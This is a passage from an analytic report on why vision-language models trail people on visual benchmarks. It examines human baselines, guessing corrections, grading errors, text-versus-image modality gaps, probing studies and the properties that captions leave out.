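The correction assumes that people without the pictures would guess as well as the model, but Guo and colleagues didn't test this. It also assumes that a model which can't work out the answer guesses equally well with or without the picture. That isn't always true, because a model that misreads a picture can do worse than it would without it. When asked which side of a player a puck passed, GPT-6 Astra answered correctly on an attempt without the video but incorrectly on all three attempts with it.

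The blind score is probably too low, because the instructions for the blind run told the model not to guess if it lacked the information to answer. Asadi and colleagues found that such wording affects scores. GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when they told it that the picture was missing and asked it to guess than when they didn't mention the missing picture. If GPT-6 Astra could reach 20% by guessing freely, its corrected score would be 46%.

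The correction also widens the gap between still images and video. GPT-6 Astra scores 55.6% on images and 51.1% on video, a difference of 4.5 points. But lucky guesses raise its video score more, since its blind score is 11.7% on video and 2.4% on images. The corrected scores are 58% on images and 49% on video, a difference of about 9 points.

### Who the people were and what they saw

A human score can reflect how a typical person did, how the best of a group did, or how people did on questions selected because people agree on them. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, lists the human score as 100%, while the benchmark's technical paper implies about 53%. A model that scores 70% is far behind people by the first number and well ahead by the second.

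HumanSightBench has a milder version of this problem. A question that 80% of adults can solve has a 51% chance (0.8³) of passing three independent reviewers. The benchmark could contain many such questions, in which case a new group of adults would score below the 100% that the selection rule implies. The exact size of the gap is therefore unknown.

The human score on Humanity's Sixth Sense is based on one answer per task, which is enough to estimate an average but not to judge a single question. *CHART-6* (Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) uses a more careful baseline. It compares people and models on six chart-reading tests, with between 50 and 1,743 participants per test. For the one test without suitable human data, the researchers paid 50 people to answer 25 questions each from a set of 125, or about ten answers per question. One of the tests includes misleading charts that many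 people get wrong. With data like these, researchers can see which questions are hard for people, instead of removing them in advance.

People and models don't always get the same input, either. On HumanSightBench, the reviewers could zoom into the original image, while some models, though not GPT-6 Astra, received a resized one. For the videos in Humanity's Sixth Sense, most models outside Google and Meta received still frames, at two per second and up to 500 per video. The cap affects every clip longer than 250 seconds, more than a quarter of the total, and leaves one frame every 3.4 seconds in the longest clip. A model can easily miss a brief gesture between frames. But frame sampling can't be the main cause of the gap, because GPT-6 Astra is 38.5 points behind people on still images, almost as far as on the whole test.

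### Attempts, judges and answer keys

The pass@3 rule on HumanSightBench favours the models because they get three attempts and each reviewer had only one. It also rewards guessing. Applying the same rule to the blind run on Humanity's Sixth Sense would nearly double GPT-6 Astra's score, to 12.8%.

Extra attempts don't help a model that makes the same mistake every time. In one HumanSightBench question, the model has to choose which of five directions a fox is looking. Random guessing would get it right at least once in three attempts (pass@3) 49% of the time. The fox's eyes point left, but GPT-6 Astra and three other models answered "toward the observer" on every attempt because the fox's head faces forward.

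Automated judges add their own errors. Scale Labs found that its judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, agreed with human graders about 88% of the time, with more than 90% agreement on objective criteria and about 78% on subjective ones. Fu and colleagues regraded a sample of their results with another model, and the two judges agreed on roughly 97% of the answers. Random errors at that level would slightly shrink the measured gap between models and people. If a judge rejects 3% of correct answers and accepts 3% of incorrect ones, a true score of 93% appears as about 90%, while a true score of 54% hardly changes.

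Wrong answer keys are harder to detect. The judge for Humanity's Sixth Sense never sees the picture and is told to treat the written reference answer as correct, so two judges can agree on every grade and both be wrong. Some of the published examples are at least debatable. One question asks who in a room is paying the least attention to a meeting. The reference answer is a woman who is looking down, but she could have been reading her notes. GPT-6 Astra chose a man who was looking at the camera.

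Wrong answer keys probably account for at most 7 of the 46 points that GPT-6 Astra loses. A person who sees the picture correctly should also fail any question whose key is wrong, and people failed only about 36 of the 522 tasks. This reasoning fails if the people who wrote the keys and the people who took the test share the same mistaken or culturally specific reading. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this risk for questions about what someone feels or intends, and treat those scores as a measure of agreement with their annotators. But leaving out all 110 social questions hardly changes the result, with GPT-6 Astra scoring about 56% and people about 94% on the remaining 412.

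### Easy text against easy pictures

A fair comparison with easy pictures needs text questions that ordinary people also find easy, not research mathematics. SimpleBench comes close. Its more than 200 multiple-choice questions cover space, time and social situations, include trick questions, and require no specialist knowledge. According to *SimpleBench*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the benchmark's makers wanted questions that were relatively easy for people but challenging for the models of the time. HumanSightBench has a similar aim.

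The best models have now passed the human baseline of 83.7% on SimpleBench. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led in November 2025 with 76.4%, and Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%, according to Doroshenko's newsletter on benchmark records. On 8 September, Claude Fable 5.1 had 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, according to *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the browser company Tabbit. Four of the models listed there were also tested on Humanity's Sixth Sense.

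| | SimpleBench (text) | Humanity's Sixth Sense (images and video) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 83.7% | 93.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | 40.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 41.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% | 34.5% |

All four models score within 3 points of people on the text test, SimpleBench, but trail them by about 40 points or more on the visual test. Guessing can't explain this difference. SimpleBench has six options per question, so random choice would score 16.7%, and after the same correction for guessing, GPT-6 Astra still covers nearly all of the distance from chance to the human score.

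The human score on SimpleBench is not very precise. Tabbit reports that nine native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics answered 25 random questions each. With 225 answers in total, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way even if the nine people were equally able, so we can't tell from these data whether Claude Fable 5.1 is better than people at these questions. But an error of 5 points is small compared with the gap on the visual test.

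The age of the tests is a more serious problem for the comparison. SimpleBench dates from 2024, so developers have had two years to improve on questions like these. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best of the 2024 models on its leaderboard, scored 41.7%, which is 37% of the way from random choice to the human level. That is a lower starting point than GPT-6 Astra's 54% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, which appeared only in October 2026. Scores tend to start low on tests designed around the weaknesses of current models, so some of the difference between the two columns may disappear once developers have worked on the visual questions for as long.

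A better comparison would use a new text test with free-form answers and the same review process as Humanity's Sixth Sense. Today's models might well do worse on it than on SimpleBench, though they would have to score about 40 points lower to match the visual gap. The new test would still cover different things than the visual one, so researchers have to present the same question as text and as a picture to find out how much of the difficulty comes from the picture itself.

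## What is lost when the same question comes as a picture instead of text?

Most vision-language models lose some accuracy when they see a text question as an image of the same words. In the most careful experiment, the models could read the words almost perfectly but still solved fewer problems. The loss is larger, about 20 points on average, when natural pictures replace some of the words. Most models then have trouble mainly with recognising what the pictures stand for.

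### Changing only the format

Giving a model the same questions once as text and once as images, with everything else unchanged, is a cleaner experiment than comparing SimpleBench with Humanity's Sixth Sense. Both versions require the same knowledge and reasoning, and a wrong answer key affects both. The experiment needs no human baseline because it compares the same model's scores on the two versions.

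The modality gap is a model's accuracy on the text version of a set of questions minus its accuracy on the image version. A model that answers 80% correctly from text and 70% from images has a gap of 10 points. (Some older papers use the phrase for the distance between image and text vectors inside a model.) The gap also shrinks when the text score falls, so a model that does badly on the text can't have a large gap.

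### Questions printed as images

*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) tested about 30 models on 1,500 questions from existing benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. Each question appears once as text and once as an image of the same text. Two thirds of the questions are about a picture, which both versions include, and the other 500 are plain knowledge questions. Most models scored between 2 and 14 points lower overall when the question was an image.

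| Model | Question as text | Question as image | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 81.9% | 80.3% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.1 |
| InternVL3.5-241B-A28B | 71.9% | 58.2% | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5% | 57.8% | 11.7 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 61.9% | 61.6% | 0.3 |
| NEO-9B-SFT | 59.5% | 28.5% | 31.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.3% | 50.2% | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.1% | 52.3% | 6.8 |

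Model size is a poor predictor of how much performance drops when a question comes as a picture instead of text. The 241-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 loses more than the 8-billion-parameter version, and MiMo-VL, with 7 billion parameters, loses almost nothing.

The gap also depends on the font and size of the text. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, whose overall gap is 3.1 points, loses 7.7 points with 9-point type and 9.2 with a font that imitates brush handwriting. It loses almost nothing with large, standard type. Some of any measured gap may therefore come from text that is hard to read.

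A month later, *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on seven benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-5.2 lost only 1.4 points when the questions were shown as images instead of text. The same model had lost 13.0 points on the 500 knowledge questions in VISTA-Bench, which also seem to come from MMLU. Its text scores differed too, at 92.3% in one study and 83.2% in the other, so the two teams must have used different settings or a different mix of questions. The gap measured in one study is therefore a poor guide to how the model would do in another.

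The largest drop was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% from text and 30.7% from images, a gap of almost 63 points. InternVL3-8B lost 35 points. None of the other five models lost more than a fraction of a point, but two of them had scored under 20% from text, so their scores had little room to fall.

Where the instruction appears can matter more than how the problem looks in the image. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 94.9% of the GSM8K problems when the image contained both the instruction and the problem, but 4.5% when Sun and colleagues put the instruction in a text message next to the image. The problem was equally legible both times, so poor reading can't explain the difference.

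Sun and colleagues also argue that plain renderings of text exaggerate the gap, because models have seen more real documents than black type on an empty canvas. They report that five models scored 10 to 34 points higher on questions about scientific articles when given images of the pages instead of the text. But GPT-5.2 also did better with a plain rendering of the text (70%) than with the text itself (52%). Since the rendering adds no information, the text score was probably low for some other reason. On 100 questions about Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.2 fell from 97.5% with text to 71.7% with screenshots, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 80.0% to 83.5%.

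### Reading errors and reasoning errors

A model can fail on a printed problem because it misreads the text or because it reasons badly about text it can read. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, a paper from November 2026, separated these causes with 500 competition maths problems. Each model worked on every problem in three ways:

1. from the original text;
2. from an image of the text;
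3. from its own transcript, which it first made from the image and then received as a new text question, without the image.

If the model misreads an exponent, the error will be in the transcript and the third run will probably fail too. The drop from text to transcript therefore measures the cost of misreading. Any further drop from transcript to image occurs even though the model can read the problem. The two parts add up to the whole gap:

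text − image = (text − transcript) + (transcript − image).

| Model | Text | Own transcript | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1% | 44.7% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 52.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5% | 76.4% | 70.9% |

The models scored 7.2 points lower on average when they worked from the image instead of the text. When they worked from their own transcripts of the images, they did about as well as with the original text, so misreading explains almost none of the gap. When Lau and colleagues squeezed the same text into a square image, the gap grew for all four models, but using the transcripts still recovered most or all of the loss.

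One example asks what power of 4 equals 8. Qwen2.5-VL-7B worked out 3/2 from both the text and the image versions. Its final answer was 3/2 for the text but 4 to the power 3/2 for the image, although it had evidently read the problem in the image correctly.

The control shows that a model can read the text when reading is its only task, but the model may read less carefully when it is also solving the problem. Prompting it to describe the image and then solve the problem in the same answer should help with that. This prompt raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 39.9% to 52.1%, which closed its gap, but hardly changed the scores of the other three models.

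The paper also reports that Qwen3-VL-8B had correctly transcribed 92% of the problems it got wrong from images, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The model transcribed 484 of all 500 problems correctly, so nearly all its errors were bound to be on those. It also fails about a quarter of the problems when it gets them as text, so most of its errors on the image versions have nothing to do with the image.

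Liu and colleagues attribute more of the loss to reading, which they conclude is a key bottleneck. They used text-recognition software to convert their images back into text. With the best of the three programs, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 52.3% to 56.0%, compared with 59.1% on the original text. InternVL3.5-8B recovered about three quarters of its loss. However, these gains could come from the software reading better than the model or from the input being text. In the maths experiment, turning the input into text was enough by itself, because the models wrote the transcripts. The two studies used different questions and typography, so misreading may still matter more in VISTA-Bench.

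Newer and larger models also score lower from pictures than from text. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.6 Flash all score at least 93.8% on the printed maths problems, but each scores 2 to 3 points higher from text. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they lose 10.1, 8.3 and 4.2 points respectively. The main comparison for these models doesn't include the transcript run, so misread formulas could account for part of the loss.

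### Shorter answers, and how to repair them

Sun and colleagues noticed that some models write much less when the question is an image. Answers from Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 618 characters with text and 32 with images. One problem asks how fast a hiker must walk the rest of a 12-mile trail to average 4 miles per hour overall, after covering the first 6 miles in two hours. When given the text, the model worked out that 6 miles and one hour remained and answered 6, but when given the image, it wrote only "12".

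The types of error fit this explanation, because skipping steps should do the most harm in arithmetic. In a sample of 4,195 wrong answers, calculation errors made up 11.1% of the errors on text and 16.7% of those on images, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed.

To repair the habit, the researchers trained each model on its own solutions. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they did the following:

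1. They gave the model about 7,000 GSM8K training problems as text and kept the solutions that reached the right answer.
2. They paired each solution with an image of the same problem.
3. They trained the model to produce that solution from the image. They adjusted only the language model and left the vision encoder as it was.

The training took about two hours on one processor. Accuracy on the image version of the test rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, and text accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1%. For InternVL3-8B, the same method cut the gap between text and image accuracy from 35.5 points to 0.2. Since the vision encoder didn't change, the visual tokens must already have contained the information needed to solve the problems. In a variant that also adjusted the encoder, keeping the wrong solutions in the training set lowered accuracy by only about a point, to 91.3%. The model seems to have learned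 mainly to write out its steps, which it could already do with text.

The fix was less convincing on MMLU. Training on MMLU questions cut the gap between Qwen3-VL-8B's text and image scores from 7.4 points to 0.5, but mostly by making the model worse at text. Its image score rose only from 71.0% to 71.7%, so its text score must have fallen by more than 6 points.

Shorter answers can't fully explain the loss either. In Lau and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote slightly more from images than from text (985 tokens against 949) and still scored almost 5 points lower. Their prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the GSM8K prompt only specified how to mark the final answer. Plausibly, images make some models skip the working unless the prompt asks for it, which can lower arithmetic scores by tens of points, and a smaller loss remains when the models write out the steps. Nobody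 has confirmed this by running both prompts on the same problems. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't fully establish the cause and that other prompts might reduce the effect.

Lau and colleagues' own fix, TIGER, collects maths problems that a model solves from text but not from an image, then uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers from the image. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 70.9% to 82.4% on the printed maths test, above its original text score of 75.5%. Much of that gain came from practising maths, because training on the same problems as text raised its image score to 79.3%. The training format mattered more for the other three models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, went from 58.3% to 64.8% with image training but only to 58.5% with text training.

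### Natural pictures in place of words

Printed words are an unusual kind of picture, because reading them recovers the whole question. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, July 2026) replaces some of the words in MMLU questions with pictures of what they mean. For instance, the model gets a picture of cards in the middle of a sentence instead of the word "cards". The benchmark has 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each, and an image generator made nearly all of the pictures.

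All 42 models did worse with the pictures. The gap averaged 19.6 points and ranged from 4.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. For a group of nine models, the gap was 13.5 points on questions with one picture and around 20 on questions with more than one.

Two controls on the same nine models help locate the problem. In the first, the researchers restored all the words and put blank white images of the same size in front of the question. In the second, they replaced the same words with images of the printed words. The table gives results for five of the models.

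| Model | Text only | Text plus blank images | Word printed in an image | Natural picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 98.3% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 90.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3% | 93.8% | 87.3% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 92.3% | 90.6% | 76.1% |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0% | 70.2% | 31.5% | 30.1% |

Adding blank images changed accuracy by no more than a point for any of the nine models, so the extra visual tokens and the longer input they create don't explain the drop. Pictures with content could still be distracting. When Lau and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B the full text of a maths problem together with its printed image, the model scored 73.1%, against 75.5% with the text alone.

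Seven of the nine models lost between 0.4 and 7.0 points with images of printed words, far less than they lost with natural pictures. These models can handle an image in the middle of a sentence, and most of their loss with natural pictures comes from trouble working out what the picture stands for. The other two models, LLaVA-OV-7B and InternVL3-1B, lost nearly as much with printed words as with natural pictures, so poor reading may be enough to explain their gap.

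Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't reliably narrow the gap. It widened Qwen3-VL-4B's gap by about 3 points and narrowed the 8B version's by a similar amount. Models trained specifically to reason at length have smaller gaps, 10.1 points on average against 25.5 for the others, but they may differ in other ways too.

The size of these gaps depends on how Hua and colleagues chose the questions and pictures. They kept a question only if Gemini 2.0 Flash could solve it as text, failed when the words were missing, and could solve it from captions of the pictures. When GPT-5-mini replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash, the ranking of the nine models stayed the same, but most of the gaps grew. Gemini 3 Flash's gap, for example, grew from 4.2 to 7.7 points. On a smaller set of questions, models scored 4.6 points lower with photographs from the web than with generated pictures, probably because photographs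 contain more irrelevant detail.

People might also do worse on this test when the question comes as pictures. When two annotators chose the intended concept for 213 of the pictures from four options, they were right 92% and 89% of the time. If errors at that rate were spread evenly, a person would misidentify at least one picture in more than a third of the questions, given 4.6 pictures per question. The errors actually cluster in specialist subjects, and many would not change the answer. Nobody measured how well people answer the questions with pictures, so we don't know how much of the 19.6-point gap comes from weaknesses in the models and how much comes from information the pictures fail to convey.

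### Scenes that text cannot replace

A modality gap only makes sense if the text and the picture contain the same information, and for most everyday scenes nobody can write such a text. A description of the egg trays in HumanSightBench could give the number of rows and columns, but that would leave only the arithmetic. A description that only mentions three egg trays omits the information needed to answer the question. The library shelf has the same problem, because the difficulty is noticing which gaps matter. A list of every pixel's colour would contain everything, but people couldn't answer from it.

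These tests can therefore show that a model fails to use its language skills on an image it can read, but not how much it misses in an ordinary photograph. The better models also lose too few points on these tests to explain why models trail people by about 40 points on natural scenes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, loses 1.6 points on VISTA-Bench and 6.2 on TokenSwap.

The gap also doesn't seem to be a single trait that a model has more or less of. Hua and colleagues compared their results with those from SEAM, a benchmark that presents chess positions, molecules, music and graphs both as notation and as pictures. Among the eight models tested on both, those with large gaps on one were no more likely to have large gaps on the other.

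The effects of the repairs support the same conclusion. TIGER, which trains only on printed maths problems, raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 54.5% to 65.8% on MathVerse, a test of maths problems with diagrams. The four models gained only 0.6 to 2.6 points on RoboSpatial-Home, which asks about the positions of objects in real rooms.

The printed-text gap is also a weak argument for collecting more photographs, since both fixes for it worked without them. For natural pictures, however, training with images helped in one study. Hua and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on about 117,000 additional text samples in which pictures replaced some of the words, and its gap on their benchmark fell from 23.2 to 16.7 points. Training on the same samples as plain text instead increased the gap from 23.2 to 26.8.

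## Why do models that reason well still misread pictures?

Vision-language models misread pictures mainly because the language model makes poor use of the visual detail it receives. In the clearest test, a small readout network recovered exact counts of coloured blocks from a model's visual tokens for 65% of objects, while the model itself got 3% right. Some detail is probably lost earlier, and much of the problem seems to come from training on captions, which seldom give the number or position of objects. Nearly all this evidence comes from open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, because outside researchers can't look inside the leading commercial ones.

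### What gets lost before the language model

Shrinking a picture blurs it, and more detail may be lost because the encoder has to fit each patch into a vector of fixed length, however much the patch contains. Training can also lead the encoder to discard detail. Many encoders, such as OpenAI's CLIP, learned to match pictures with captions by giving each picture a vector close to that of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch. If only one picture in the batch shows cats, the encoder can match it to its caption without encoding whether there are five cats or six.

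Researchers train probes to find out which details of a picture survive inside a model. A probe is a small network that predicts a fact about the picture, such as the position of a point, from the model's internal vectors while the model itself stays fixed. If the probe succeeds where the full model fails, the vectors contained the detail but the model didn't use it. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), a study of charts, calls this an extraction failure, as opposed to a perceptual failure, in which the encoder never represented the detail.

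BedBench, the benchmark in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), shows objects built from 10 to 15 coloured cubes, each from two opposite sides. In one task, the model must count the cubes of each colour and get every count right. Thirty volunteers answered one such question each, and 93.3% got it right, while the best of 16 models scored 7.2%.

In one experiment, researchers trained probes on 800 similar objects and tested them on 100 new ones. For Qwen3.5-27B, a probe on the encoder's output got every count right for 61.7% of the objects, and a probe on the visual tokens entering the language model did so for 65.0%. The full model scored 3.0%. For Gemma 4 31B, the encoder probe scored 44.7% and the full model 4.0%.

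This comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on 800 objects while the models were not. But when the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B's language model on the same objects, leaving the encoder and the connecting layer unchanged, its score rose to 68.6%. So the visual tokens already contained the counts for most objects, but the language model hadn't learned to extract them.

The encoder may have lost the counts for the remaining objects, or the probes may have needed more training data, since they were still improving as the training set grew from 200 to 800 objects. Simpler probes, which used the average of all patch vectors and far fewer training objects, had recovered at most 3.5%. A probe's failure to recover a detail is therefore weak evidence that the encoder lost it.

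The 3D view also makes the task much harder. Qwen3.5-27B solved 52.4% of the problems when the same blocks were shown flat as separate tiles, and 89.8% if gold and yellow counted as one colour. In the 3D version, counting them as one colour raised its score only to 6.0%.

Probes on diagrams gave similar results. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), probes could read every tested property of the diagrams from the vision encoder, and the signals persisted at the image positions inside the language model. But both studies used clean, artificial pictures. A photograph full of small objects requires far higher resolution, so these results don't rule out serious losses of information in the encoder on an image like HumanSightBench's 106 coloured rings.

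### Different circuits for text and pictures

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compares what happens inside a language model when it gets the same task as text and as a picture. A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and neurons transform the information at each token. A circuit is a small set of heads and neurons that can account for most of the model's performance on one task.

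They used three models (Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B) and five tasks, each in a text and a picture version. In one task, the model counts the bananas in a list of words or in an image. The others involve arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene. To find the circuit for one version of a task, they did the following:

1. They paired each question with another of the same type that has a different answer, for instance a picture with three bananas and one with five.
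2. For each head and neuron, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct answer would change if that component behaved as it does on the other question. Testing the components one by one would have taken too long, so they used an approximation that scores them all at once.
3. They ranked the components and kept the smallest top group that preserved over 80% of the model's preference for the right answer when every other component behaved as it does on the other question.

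On average, the circuits contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for pictures. To measure overlap, Nikankin and colleagues divided the number of components the two circuits shared by the number in at least one of them, then corrected for the overlap between random sets of the same size. The overlap averaged 18%. It was almost zero for the components that process the list or the image, 12% for those that process the question, and 38% for those that produce the answer. The 12% is surprising because the question is worded almost identically in both versions.

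Different components can do the same job, so the researchers swapped parts between the picture and text circuits. The picture circuit worked about as well with the text circuit's components for the question or the answer, and vice versa. When they swapped the components that process the list or image, performance fell to the level of randomly chosen components. The important difference is therefore in how the model processes the picture, before it deals with the question.

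Visual tokens become more similar to the tokens of the equivalent text as they pass through the model's layers. But this happens slowly, and by the time the visual tokens are most similar, the question's tokens have already collected the information they use. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether this delay matters by running each picture through the model twice. They saved the visual tokens from a layer in the upper half of the model on the first run, then inserted them into a layer in the lower half on the second. This raised accuracy on the picture tasks by 4.6 points on average, closing 32% of the gap to text, without any training.

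Giving text tokens the same extra processing produced smaller gains in about 79% of cases, so the extra processing alone does not seem to fully explain the improvement. The average gain depends heavily on one result, 17.8 points for Pixtral on the mood task, and would be under 4 points without it. The researchers also tried many pairs of layers and reported the best, which may overstate the method's benefit. On facts about people and landmarks, the method added only 0.3 to 2.4 points. Late processing therefore seems to cause part of the gap, but about two thirds remains unexplained.

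### When the picture becomes usable

*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason for the delay. Text tokens enter the language model with little more than the spelling and basic identity of a word, and they gain meaning from context layer by layer. Visual tokens come from an encoder that has already done similar processing. The model therefore processes the text in its early layers and draws on the picture later. In PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, the visual tokens changed little over the first ten, and the model's attention to them peaked in the second-to-last layer.

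The researchers also replaced the visual tokens in the last three layers with copies from early layers. The model's predictions barely changed, whereas doing the same with text tokens changed them completely. Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that the visual information is ready early, before the model uses it. But the predictions would also have barely changed if they hardly depended on the visual tokens by the last three layers. Consistent with this, when the researchers switched off the 20 attention heads that attend most to the picture, caption accuracy fell from 83% to 66%, but accuracy on questions stayed at 68%.

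Other evidence suggests that the early layers do process the picture. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) used probes on segmentation, the task of marking which parts of an image belong to which object, and found that visual information built up over the first two thirds of the language model and then dropped steeply. The experiment that fed later visual tokens back to earlier layers also suggests that early layers process the picture, because it could not have helped if the layers in between had left those tokens unchanged. Shanbhag and colleagues' claim that visual tokens stay almost unchanged is less certain, because they used only 100 to 200 images and mostly a single question, about the number of objects. The studies agree that much of the visual information becomes usable late.

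### Failing to see or failing to know

A model can also see a picture correctly but lack the knowledge to answer. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separated failures of recognition from failures of knowledge with about 7,000 questions, such as where the insect in a photograph is native to. To test recognition, they checked whether the model said yes to the correct name and no to three wrong names of the same kind. If it passed but answered the original question wrongly, they asked again with the name included. A correct answer this time meant the model knew the fact but had failed to retrieve it from the picture. The table shows the range across four open models.

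| Outcome | Plants and animals | People, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 6–26% | 9–23% |
| Recognised it, but needed the name to answer | 13–21% | 14–21% |
| Recognised it, but was wrong even with the name | 51–64% | 37–38% |
| Correct | at most 21% | at most 35% |

Missing knowledge was the most common cause of failure. The recognition test is lenient because confirming a moth's name is easier than coming up with it, so a stricter test would move some cases into the first row. But a model that answers wrongly even when it has the name lacks the fact, however strict the recognition test is. Vo and colleagues also removed every question that any of the models could answer with a blank image, which probably made the remaining set harder.

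These results have little bearing on questions that adults find easy, such as counting eggs in a tray, because those require no special knowledge. The second row is more relevant. In 13–21% of cases, the model could recognise the subject and had learned the fact, but didn't connect the two. Vo and colleagues cite two earlier studies that attribute this to late recognition, where the model identifies the subject only after the layers that recall facts have run.

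### Reasoning from its own captions

If a model has the information but doesn't use it, writing the information down first should help. Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Caption This, Reason That* with pictures of everyday objects in one of four corners. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to caption each picture, then gave it the task with the captions instead of the pictures. For comparison, they also tested it with the pictures and captions together, and with captions that were correct by construction. The table shows accuracy on the simplest tasks, which ask about the location or category of an object or compare two objects.

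| The model received | Location | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 44.3% | 83.7% |
| Pictures and its own captions | 54.5% | 77.5% |
| Its own captions | 73.0% | 85.0% |
| Correct captions | 99.3% | 81.7% |

Across all tasks, replacing the pictures with the model's own captions raised scores by 18.3 points on location and 3.5 on category. Adding the pictures back removed much of the benefit. Replacing pictures with captions also helped GPT-4o and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. Weng and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is bringing visual information into the reasoning, rather than perception or reasoning itself.

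The location scores in the table support only about half of that conclusion. The model scores 55 points lower with pictures than with correct captions, and using its own captions recovers 29 of those points. It loses the other 26 because its captions were wrong or unclear, which means it failed either to see the locations or to describe them. The captioning prompt also specified what to look for, namely the category and location of each object. Captions would help much less with the tangled lines in BabyVision, which are harder to put into words than four corners.

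In a cleaner example, BedBench trained Qwen3.5-27B to count the cubes of each colour, then asked it which colours were the most common. The model was right 35.0% of the time from the pictures and 74.2% of the time when given its own counts as text. On objects where all its counts were correct, the scores were 40.8% and 99.4%. The model could count the cubes and compare the counts, but when a question required both, it usually failed unless the counts were written out.

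### What captions leave out

People write captions for other people, who can see the picture or don't need every detail. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a crowd photo captioned "at the game today!", which doesn't mention that there are 37 people in it. Writing "a cat left of a dog" instead of "a cat and a dog" suggests that their positions matter, so people normally leave them out. They have even less reason to mention what is absent.

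Kamath and colleagues searched four collections of training data for words that express position, number, negation or time. They checked samples by hand because a match for "right of" may come from "right of way", which doesn't describe position. The table shows the estimated share of texts that describe each property of the picture.

| | LAION-2B (web captions) | COCO (captions by annotators) | LLaVA-1.5 training data | Molmo training data |
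|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 2.2% |
| Number | 1.7% | 10.4% | 6.0% | 16.8% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| Time (before or after) | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of the LAION captions. But rarity can't fully explain poor counting, because LAION-2B has roughly two billion captions, and 1.7% of them is still more than 30 million examples.

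Captions mention causes even less often. *What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?* (Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found causal wording in about 0.08% of 5.2 million web captions and in only 53 of about 416,000 COCO captions. In the same paper, models that had to choose between statements such as "the rain is caused by the woman holding an umbrella" and the reverse scored between 42% and 58%, where guessing gives 50% and people score 98–99%. But people can tell that umbrellas don't cause rain without seeing the picture, and a language model given only the text also scored close to chance. The test therefore shows that these models have trouble with causal wording, not necessarily with seeing causes.

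The usual training objective makes these omissions worse. Many vision-language models compute the loss only on text tokens, so the picture affects training only where it helps to predict the next word. If a caption says "a group of cats", the loss is no higher when the model can't tell how many there are. Even when a caption does mention a visible property, the model may be able to predict it without the picture, by guessing what such pictures usually contain. If it gives the word "yellow" a probability of 95% after "a ripe banana is", the loss on that word is 0.05 (−ln 0.95), and using the picture can reduce the loss by at most that amount.

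### Answers from expectation

A model that has learned to guess well probably ignores the picture sometimes, as when four models read "cirto" in a speech bubble as "grito". Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, looked for such cases by blurring the part of the picture that a question asks about. Across six open models and three benchmarks, the blur hardly changed the next-token probabilities on 40% to 97% of the questions. Blurring the whole picture almost always changed the probabilities in the one model for which Zhang reports this check.

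Zhang then took 83 questions on which blurring the picture had barely affected Qwen3-VL-8B. The six models' encoders had registered the blur, since probes on them could tell blurred pictures from clear ones 72–79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the models changed their answers on only 2–11% of these questions.

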